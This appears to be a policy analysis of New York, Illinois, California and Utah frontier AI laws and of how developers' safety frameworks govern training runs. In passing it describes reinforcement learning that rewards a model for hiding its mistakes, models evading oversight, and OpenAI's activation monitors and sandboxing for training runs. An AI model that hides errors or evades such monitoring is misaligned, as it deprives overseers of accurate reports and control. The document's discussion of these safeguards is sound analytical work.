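The two clauses also apply to different companies. The first print would have covered a startup with no revenue and $150 million to spend on computing. Section 1428 applies only to companies that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue, so the same startup could train its model without filing anything.

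A company that has already filed a statement does not need a new one for each training run, but its existing statement must remain "current" throughout development. A developer must renew its statement every two years, when ownership of the model changes hands, and whenever there is a material change to its information. Suppose an investment fund raises its stake in a private AI lab from 4% to 6% three weeks into a training run. The fund now belongs on the list of owners, so the lab needs to renew, and the section allows no grace period. Read literally, the section requires the lab to stop any training in New York until it files, though a regulator would be unlikely to insist on that.

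Large frontier developers must also cover the cost of running the program, which the department divides among them "in pro rata shares". The act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or anything else. As the act is worded, a company that disputed its bill and refused to pay would lose the right to develop frontier models in the state.

It is also unclear what counts as developing a model "in part" in New York. Training a model in a Buffalo data centre clearly counts, and selecting training data in Manhattan for a run in Texas probably does too. A company that does all its training and research elsewhere could delay filing until it deploys the model to New Yorkers. This is unlikely to matter for the leading developers, because they already offer models in New York and one statement covers the whole company.

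The penalty for ignoring the section is small. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid share. A company that trained a model for 100 days without a statement would owe $100,000, a trivial part of the cost of the run. The Attorney General might add a penalty of up to $1 million, since a missing statement is arguably a failure to "transmit a compliant document". The penalty clause also refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act doesn't define, presumably meaning a frontier model made by a large developer.

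Section 1428 does not let the office order a company to stop training. The June 2025 text would have allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction, but the amended penalty section lists only monetary penalties. The Act still preserves remedies under other laws, and New York's Executive Law allows the Attorney General to seek an injunction against a business that persistently breaks the law. A judge could perhaps use that law to halt development by a company that refused to file, though the company could end the matter the same day by filing.

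The section uses the word "develop", but the Future of Privacy Forum's summary says that large developers may not "operate" a model in New York without filing, which makes the section sound like a condition on running a finished product.

The filings may at least help outsiders, because the office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, without their contact details. A company that concludes it is below the computing threshold does not have to tell anyone, but rivals, journalists and its own staff can see that its name is missing from the list and ask why.

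### Could the office write rules on training?

The first part of section 1429 allows the office to adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". Under the second, the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would promote safety and transparency. The section gives an expressly open-ended list of examples: information after a critical safety incident, the sharing of plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

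The office could probably affect training just by explaining the Act's terms. For instance, it could decide that a model scoring another model's attempts during reinforcement learning is in "internal use", so the developer must include its assessments of the risk in its quarterly summaries. It could also specify how much detail a framework must include about protections that a company applies during training. These rules would put existing duties into practice, which the first part of section 1429 allows.

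Compulsory disclosure about training also looks possible. A regulation might require large developers to report how much computing power they used, or to notify the office when they begin a training run above the threshold, since both would be "additional reporting". The notification duty would also be tied to the start of training, and it would give the office more useful information than the ownership statement does. A developer could object that "may consider" only allows the office to think about such requirements, but a court would probably reject that reading because it would make the sentence nearly pointless.

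The disclosure statement might offer another route, because section 1428 requires it to contain "all the information required by the office". The office could try to add questions about models in training. But the specific items that follow all concern the company's identity, owners and contacts, and a court might limit the form to similar matters.

Rules about training methods are much harder to justify. If the office banned laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses from training data, or required a developer to halt a run after a failed test, the rule would not implement any provision of the Act, because none deals with choosing data or stopping a run. Neither rule is about reporting, either. The Act's history would also count against the office, since the Legislature repealed a ban on risky deployment in the same bill that created the office. New York's courts have been strict about agency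 overreach. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's smoking restrictions because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the Legislature. A rule on training methods would invite the same challenge.

So far the office has focused on registration. Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register through its new portal, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state can act against developers that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to say how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act: OpenAI, Anthropic must register*.

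Hochul also launched a $55 million research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre could give the office technical expertise that a financial regulator lacks. The Act does not let the office reject a framework it finds weak, but a review could show that the framework is not detailed enough to comply.

The department has issued some guidance. National Law Review reports that companies should send their internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, so the first regular deadline would be 30 April 2027. Its guide, from late November 2026, mentions no proposed or adopted regulation under section 1429, on training or any other subject. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes preparations for registration, incident reports and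 enforcement. The office therefore appears not to have used its rulemaking power by the end of November.

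## Illinois's SB 315: yearly audits of developers

Illinois took most of SB 315 from California, and the bill's filing requirement closely follows New York's. Its main addition is a yearly outside audit of large frontier developers. California's Legislature cut audits from SB 53 before passing it, and New York's sponsors dropped them from the RAISE Act. Illinois is therefore the only one of the three states where an outside auditor must check whether a developer keeps the promises in its safety framework, including any about training.

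### How the audit works

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The framework requirement also begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the Act takes effect. Suppose the large retailer from the earlier examples starts its first frontier training run on 1 March 2028. It must have a framework that day, and from 30 May it must hire an auditor every year. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit and doesn't specify what period it must cover, so the first report might not appear until 2029.

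The developer chooses and pays its auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the Act bars each from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". An accounting firm that owns shares in the developer clearly has one, but it is less clear whether a firm that earns large fees from installing the developer's products for clients does too. The Act also doesn't stop an auditor from assigning someone to the audit who left the developer a month earlier, though the report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the audit staff.

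The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. No state body approves auditors in advance. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

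The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention access to the model or require the auditor to run any tests, so an auditor could complete the audit using only documents and interviews.

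The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirements;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them real authority;
- the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

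Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency agency, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer can redact that version too, so officials may learn little more than the public does. Trade secrets are one ground for redaction. Training data and methods are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so the passages about training may be the most likely to be redacted. The Attorney General might still obtain the full report in a lawsuit, and the Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests.

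A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. A bad report carries no penalty itself, but if the auditor finds that the company broke its framework, the Attorney General can sue over the breach and use the report as a starting point for gathering evidence. The Act doesn't let the auditor or the emergency agency stop a training run because of an audit's findings.

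### Compliance, not safety

The audit covers compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The rules on incident reports, state filings and whistleblowers are elsewhere, so Latham & Watkins overstate the audit's scope when they describe it as a check on compliance with the whole Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* is closer, referring to the Act's "framework requirements". The firm also calls the audits "safety audits of frontier AI models", but an auditor doesn't have to decide whether any model is safe.

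Suppose a developer's framework contains three promises about training. The developer will remove laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses from its pre-training data. It will test a snapshot of the model for biological weapons skills every four weeks. If a snapshot exceeds a certain threshold, training will stop until the head of safety allows it to resume. The framework contains no rules about reinforcement learning. The developer trains its model from January to August 2028, and the auditor arrives that autumn.

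| What happened in the training run | Could the auditor fault it? |
|---|---|
| Engineers switched off the data filter for nine days to save time | Yes, if the lapse was material |
| Seven weeks passed between two tests | Yes, if the delay was material |
| A snapshot passed the threshold, training stopped, and the head of safety approved more that afternoon | Not the decision itself, but perhaps the controls, if the head of safety answers to the person running the training |
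| The company changed its rule from a test every four weeks to one every eight | No, if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| The threshold was so high that a dangerous model could stay below it | Probably not, because companies set their own thresholds |
| Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes | Not under the framework, which has no rule about this |

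The last two problems could easily matter more than a late test. An auditor could report that a company complied fully even though it had trained a dangerous model. It could also report a material deviation by a company whose model was harmless.

In two situations the auditor would come closer to judging safety. The first involves Section 10's ban on false statements. If the developer announced that its training never rewards deception, and presented this as protection against catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to compare the announcement with how the developer actually scored the model's attempts. Deciding whether a statement about catastrophic risk is misleading can require the auditor to assess the risk itself.

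The second involves gaps in the framework. An auditor could argue, as a regulator could under SB 53, that a framework is incomplete if it ignores dangers that arise before release. But the auditor could not require the company to address those dangers with particular data or a particular training method. The recommendations in an audit report only have to address how the company can comply better.

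The framework also affects what the auditor can see. A company that promises to filter its training data will have to show the auditor records of the filtering, while one with no rules about training could argue that its training records aren't "reasonably necessary" for the audit. Making more promises about training also gives the auditor more to fault, which may discourage companies from making them.

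Illinois adds to this problem by using California's looser wording for what a framework must describe. But developers will probably publish one framework for all three states, and the extra detail New York requires would then give the Illinois auditor more to check.

Under the five-way test, the audit is mainly a form of disclosure, and it also strengthens the indirect effect of a company's own promises. A developer doesn't have to pass an audit before starting or continuing a training run. The audit could still change how people behave during a run, because an engineer who expects an outsider to read the filter's records later has a reason to leave the filter on.

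Auditors also need employees to tell them about things the documents leave out. The Act's list of people to whom safety staff can report a danger or violation doesn't include auditors. However, the Act also adds a sentence to Illinois's general Whistleblower Act that protects employees who disclose a violation of SB 315 in good faith. That sentence doesn't limit who can receive the disclosure, so it appears to protect an engineer who tells the auditor about the nine days without a filter.

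Illinois's general Whistleblower Act also protects employees who tell a government agency about a practice they believe in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The Act could therefore protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a dangerous training run that broke no law, whereas California's general whistleblower law may not.

### State filings, reports and local rules

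From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the program's costs. As in New York, this makes filing a condition of training a model in the state. The statement covers much the same company details as New York's, and the Act gives the emergency agency no power to reject a complete one.

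Illinois requires developers to renew the statement every year, while New York requires renewal every two years. The filing requirement starts a year before the safety framework requirement, so a large company that trained its first frontier model in Chicago during 2027 would have to disclose its owners to Illinois but would not yet need a safety framework under the state's law.

SB 315 has no section like the one that lets New York's office write regulations and consider new reporting requirements. The emergency agency can decide what the disclosure statement must contain, but the Act gives it no general power to make rules, so it would have even more trouble than New York's office using the law to regulate training.

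Developers must report critical safety incidents to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General, normally within 72 hours. In California, these reports go to the emergency services office. Early notice to the Attorney General, the official who can sue, could be useful if an incident during training also showed that the company had ignored its framework. Developers also send the emergency agency summaries of risks from internal use, on much the same schedule as in New York.

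Illinois also makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", so Chicago can't require its own audit or restrict training runs in the city. California bars local rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk, while the Illinois wording could also block local rules on frontier models that are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

### The argument over cost and uniformity

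The audit was controversial in committee. Shaw Local reported that Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called it an "expensive requirement" for businesses with few or no lawyers. He said they would have to spend scarce capital on lawyers and lobbyists to comply.

The law requires audits only of developers whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $500 million, which largely answers that complaint. Kudon argued that the threshold would matter less as AI companies grew. He also worried that the definition of a frontier model would cover companies that adapt someone else's model. The Illinois definition of a frontier developer is unclear on that point, but the revenue threshold would still apply to those companies. An established bank or retailer that fine-tunes a large open model therefore has more reason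 to worry about the audit than most of the startups Kudon represents.

He also objected that Illinois had broken with the plan for three states to follow the same framework in the first year of frontier AI legislation. The audit makes the laws less uniform, but a developer can have one without breaking California's or New York's law. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in those states to need only modest adjustments for the duties the three laws share. These companies have until 2028 to prepare for the audit.

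Other critics questioned who could conduct the audits and how auditors would reach their conclusions. Senate Republican Leader John Curran complained on 13 May that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments the following week added detail on who could conduct an audit, what it should include and how developers could protect confidential information. On 20 May, Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

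Linero's criticism applies more to vague promises than to specific ones. An auditor can check fairly objectively whether a company tested its model every four weeks. If the company promised only "appropriate" testing during training, the auditor has to decide what was appropriate without an agreed standard.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which would have to pay for audits, testified in support of the bill. OpenAI presented it as part of an effort to create a national standard for the most capable models and the worst harms. Anthropic, the emergency agency, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, were among those who asked for or recommended changes in the amendments. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, told lawmakers that three leading AI companies had found in their own tests that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological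 weapon.

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor, defended the audits as a way to make sure companies comply. At the signing, Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, compared the law to the safeguards governments introduced for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. The comparison makes the audit sound somewhat stronger than it is, because governments set safety standards for cars, whereas an Illinois auditor mostly applies standards the developer wrote.

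The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the General Assembly gave it final passage on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert. Governor JB Pritzker argued at the signing that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, as reported in WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). SB 315 lets developers comply through an equivalent federal regime, but only if that regime also requires independent audits.

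Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, thought the requirements were modest for such a powerful technology. He supported the bill but worried that states might treat its low baseline as the permanent standard.

### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. They address some of the questions about competence and independence that Illinois leaves open, but they don't require any developer to be audited.

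California's SB 813 creates a voluntary system for recognizing "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply, what qualifications they need and when they can lose their status. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework".

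The law expressly does not require a developer to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit as a condition of "developing, deploying, or operating" a model, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). None of its clauses applies before or during training. It could still have a small indirect effect on training, because when someone claims that developing or using an AI system caused harm, a court must treat an audit that met a recognized standard as relevant, though not conclusive. A developer might therefore have its training procedures audited in case it is sued later.

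An earlier version would also have created a state commission to write the standards auditors apply, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Gizmodo reported after the signing that SB 813 creates this commission, but the final law doesn't include it.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must report any deficiencies, possible remedies, the limits of the audit, and whether the company followed its internal safety rules that are within the audit's scope.

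These duties apply to auditors, and none depends on whether a model is still in training. If a developer hired an auditor to check its compliance with SB 53, and its framework included a promise to filter training data, the auditor might examine the filtering. But the developer could decide not to have an audit.

AB 1405 has stricter independence rules than Illinois's SB 315. It bars auditors from evaluating their own work and from assigning anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit while employed by the audited company in the past 12 months. Staff can't negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it. Licensed accountants can meet these requirements by following their profession's rules.

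It isn't clear whether the registration rule applies to an Illinois audit conducted at a developer's San Francisco office. The definition refers only to "state law", which could include another state's. But registered auditors must list the California laws under which they conduct audits, so California's Legislature probably meant only California law. Either way, the registry opens a year after Illinois's audits begin, so developers must choose their first Illinois auditors without it.

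### Utah's proposal

MLex (2026) expected California's new laws to preview what other states would do in 2027. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, withdrew a frontier AI bill earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported in December that the bill would require publishing safety protocols and reporting incidents, and would protect whistleblowers. As Fiefia described the bill, none of these duties is a condition of starting or continuing a training run.

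Fiefia said Utah lawmakers were still considering whether to make audits mandatory. He thought the public strongly supported the idea, but lawmakers wanted to avoid expanding government and to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the same panel that lawmakers should first decide what an audit would measure. He suggested that established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization create objective tests of compliance. If Utah required audits against outside standards for training, auditors could fault choices that a company's own framework allowed.

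## When a company's own safety framework contains rules about training

California's SB 53 omits the pre-training duties that were in its vetoed predecessor, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. The state can still influence training indirectly, by penalizing a company that breaks its own written rule about training. How much this affects training depends on what rules companies have written and which documents contain them.

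### How a promise becomes enforceable

According to the text reproduced by AGORA, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A developer might, for example, promise in its framework to test a model for hacking ability each time the computing power used in a training run doubles, and to pause the run until its safety team has reviewed the results.

1. Nothing in SB 53 required this promise. The developer could have chosen a different schedule, or tested only finished models.
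2. Once the promise is in the framework, the developer has to keep it.
3. In June the project is behind schedule, and managers let a run continue for ten days while the safety team is still reading the results. The developer has now broken state law, even if the results turn out to be reassuring.
4. The Attorney General has to find out, perhaps from a whistleblower.
5. The Attorney General can then sue for a penalty but not, under SB 53's penalty section, for an order to stop the run, which may be over by then anyway.

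If the developer also announced that it had followed its framework throughout, it would separately violate the ban on false statements. The ban's good-faith exception doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a developer that honestly misread its own rule could still owe a penalty for breaking it, though probably a smaller one.

As with Illinois's audits, vague promises are hard to enforce, and "we may test models during development" commits a company to almost nothing. To be enforceable, a promise probably also has to concern catastrophic risk, because SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for managing that risk. A promise to keep copyrighted novels out of the training data might not be enforceable just because it appears in the same document.

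### Which document counts

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one document for the law and another for their own safety policy.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The company identifies it as its framework under SB 53, and it also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. According to the announcement (OpenAI, 2026), the older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law.

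Anthropic made a similar division before SB 53 took effect. It announced a new Frontier Compliance Framework as its SB 53 document and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary safety policy". According to the announcement, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, with capability tiers, mitigations, protection of model weights and incident response. The announcement doesn't mention any condition for starting or continuing a training run.

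A document may be part of a company's framework under SB 53 whatever the company calls it, because the law defines a framework by its content. The Attorney General could make this argument about a document like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as its "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". OpenAI's statement that its two documents "together describe" its practices gives the argument some support.

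The companies can reasonably reply that SB 53 requires "a" framework and that they have publicly identified theirs. Anthropic also says in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and addresses SB 53's definition elsewhere. Unless a court decides otherwise, it is safer to assume that only the designated document is enforceable as a set of promises.

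The ban on false statements also covers what a developer publishes outside its framework about managing catastrophic risk. But it only requires companies to describe their voluntary practices truthfully, not to continue them. If a company was monitoring its training runs when it said so and later stopped, its original statement would not have been false.

### What the documents require during training

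OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets much stricter rules for release than for training. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy it without further mitigation. During development, by contrast, risk assessment "may take place". The assessment and mitigation processes apply to externally deployed models, and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for the risk that a model evades oversight.

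One sentence in OpenAI's framework could be read as a condition on training. Under it, a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This suggests that someone at OpenAI approves continued development, and that a model with unacceptable risk would not be approved. But OpenAI doesn't say that training must stop without approval, or specify when anyone has to ask for it. A lawyer for the company could fairly describe the sentence as permission rather than a limit.

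The security section may have more effect on a training run. OpenAI lists this among its protections: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." This means the model runs in an isolated computing environment with limited outgoing connections. Reinforcement learning involves running the model many thousands of times, so a run with open access to the internet might breach this commitment. OpenAI could dispute that reading because "by default" allows for exceptions and the sentence appears under the heading of insider threats.

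OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clearer rule about training. It sorts dangerous abilities into levels, including "High" and the more serious "Critical". Models at the High level need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and those at the Critical level also need them "during development", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. The framework dates from April 2025, months before SB 53 became law.

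Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's current voluntary policy, promises to delay development only in limited circumstances that depend partly on competitors. It also says that once AI can automate most of the company's research, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical development activities and use AI to search them for problems, including training data or processes that conflict with the published principles for its models. That would be close supervision of training, but the plan comes partly from a "roadmap" whose goals Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments.

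| Document | SB 53 framework? | During training | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Assessment "may" take place; sandboxing by default | No deployment above acceptable risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Not the designated one | Safeguards required at the Critical level | Safeguards required from the High level |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Not the designated one | Delay in limited circumstances | Published risk analysis for a significantly more capable model |

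Google DeepMind and Meta had also published frameworks before SB 53 was signed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, from September 2025, and version 1.1 of Meta's, from July. These versions may therefore not be the companies' SB 53 documents, though a company may designate a policy it already has.

Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn the company before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. When a model reaches one, company councils review and approve a response plan, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong. This could happen during training if Google DeepMind tests an unfinished model. The passage requires a plan, but the plan might not include a pause.

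Meta's 2025 framework was blunter, calling for the company to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack if the company could not mitigate the risk in the planned release setting. Whether the rule stops development therefore depends on how Meta plans to release the model. A model too dangerous to publish as open weights might be acceptable as a closely monitored service, in which case development could continue.

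Early company policies often contained rules about training. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that all three policies it examined set conditions for halting development. The policies typically called for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

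OpenAI has adopted much stricter training practices since the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also found preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, at which its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development.

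OpenAI began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

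Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and would apply stronger safeguards as it scaled up post-training.

The most ambitious proposal came from OpenAI on 28 September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

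*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. The team that wants to train a model explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. A colleague from outside the team then looks for weaknesses and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff leave a priority alert unanswered past its deadline, training pauses automatically. Discovering a flaw that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, would trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

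If a state imposed this procedure by law, it would clearly be a duty before and during training. As a company policy, it is harder to classify. In September, OpenAI was already implementing the guidelines internally and working on a framework to codify them. If OpenAI puts them in its Frontier Governance Framework, California could penalize it for going ahead with a run without a dissenting report. If they go into the Preparedness Framework or a separate document, OpenAI could probably skip the report without breaking SB 53, provided it didn't claim otherwise.

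In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the safety cases would be enough, but thought full implementation would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI also considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. The company made these commitments in a blog post, and they are more specific about training than anything in its May framework.

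### Changing a promise: Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can withdraw even a promise in its designated framework. SB 53 lets it change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The new version can be less strict than the old one, and no official has to accept the reasons.

Suppose the developer that promised to wait for its safety team at each doubling of computing power deletes that promise on 2 June, continues the run without a review on 3 June, and publishes the change on 2 July. It has probably complied with the law throughout. If it had continued the run on 1 June, a day before deleting the promise, it would have broken the law because the old rule was still in force.

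The Attorney General could argue that a company must follow the published version of its framework until it publishes a new one. That would fit the purpose of a public framework, but it's hard to reconcile with the 30 days the Act allows for publication. The Attorney General might have a better argument if the company kept citing its old framework in June as evidence that its training was safe, because those statements could mislead the public about what the company was doing.

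When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, it openly withdrew a major commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The October 2024 version had also required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing power, so doubling both computing power and the efficiency of the methods would have triggered an assessment.

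Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the unconditional pledge. It introduced public risk reports every three to six months, which cover released models and some that the company uses internally. The reports generally don't cover models that are still in training and not yet used for other work.

Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve a model that could automate the company's own research or greatly accelerate AI progress:

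- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

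Neither promise would apply if a careless rival were one month behind. An April revision made clear that Anthropic might pause in other cases too, and the current version adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so, which is a much weaker obligation than having to pause.

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

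The reasoning is coherent but open to strong objections. A pledge to pause matters most when competition discourages pausing, but the new policy no longer requires a pause under those conditions. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead and whether its rivals are safe. If every leading developer adopted the same policy, each could cite the others as its reason to continue. Anthropic responds that outside bodies should govern all the leading developers and judge their safety arguments. None of the three state laws creates a body with that power over training.

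In its announcement about SB 53, Anthropic had also argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments "as competition intensifies". Within two months of the law taking effect, Anthropic dropped its best-known commitment because of competition. It did so openly, publishing the new text with its reasons. Its policy requires it to publish any change by the day it takes effect, whereas SB 53 allows 30 days. So even if the commitment had been part of Anthropic's SB 53 framework, the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping it.

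### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation that a developer had broken its framework concerned a release. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High risk for cyberattacks as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the Preparedness Framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53.

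OpenAI replied that it believed it was in compliance, Fortune (2026) reported. The company considered the framework's wording ambiguous and had used its safety report on the model to clarify it. OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there was no sign of a penalty case by the end of November.

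The dispute raises the question of who decides what a company's promise means. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, since that party could have been clearer. But they also tend to give laws that impose penalties a narrow reading, and a judge might hesitate to fine a company for breaching a sentence with two reasonable meanings. However, the duty to comply would have little force if a company could resolve every ambiguity in its own favour afterwards.

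Promises about training would raise the same problem. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards "during development" at the Critical level. If a company discovered partway through a training run that its model had probably reached that level, the requirement could be read to mean that it must stop immediately until the safeguards were ready, or that it could add them as training continued.

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework less than four months after the complaint. A similar accusation would be harder to make under this framework, because OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The framework describes three tiers of cyber capability but doesn't assign a particular safeguard to each.

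### Whether companies will promise less

Companies may promise less in their safety frameworks because New York requires detail and Illinois requires audits. The duty to follow the framework may have the same effect even without those requirements. A company that writes down a strict pause rule and breaks it once can owe $1 million, while a rival that never mentions pausing owes nothing for the same conduct.

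The two OpenAI documents fit this worry well, since the older policy requires safeguards during development in some cases, while the legal framework mostly describes what OpenAI "may" do before release. Anthropic has likewise kept its conditions for delaying development in a voluntary policy. The timing doesn't prove that the threat of penalties caused either choice. OpenAI's framework also had to satisfy the European code, and lawyers tend to write cautiously in any compliance document.

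Company promises were also vague before they were enforceable. The April 2025 review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the new version "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked. Anthropic regarded its own policy as voluntary and removed its pledge because of competitors rather than regulators.

Companies are still making promises about training. OpenAI made several between August and November 2026, some of them expensive to keep, but announced them in blog posts rather than in its safety framework. It is hard to generalize from two companies, but so far the law seems to have influenced where they put their strictest commitments more than whether they make them. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it expected companies to answer publicly for the commitments in their frameworks or face penalties, but this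 works only for commitments that companies include in those frameworks.

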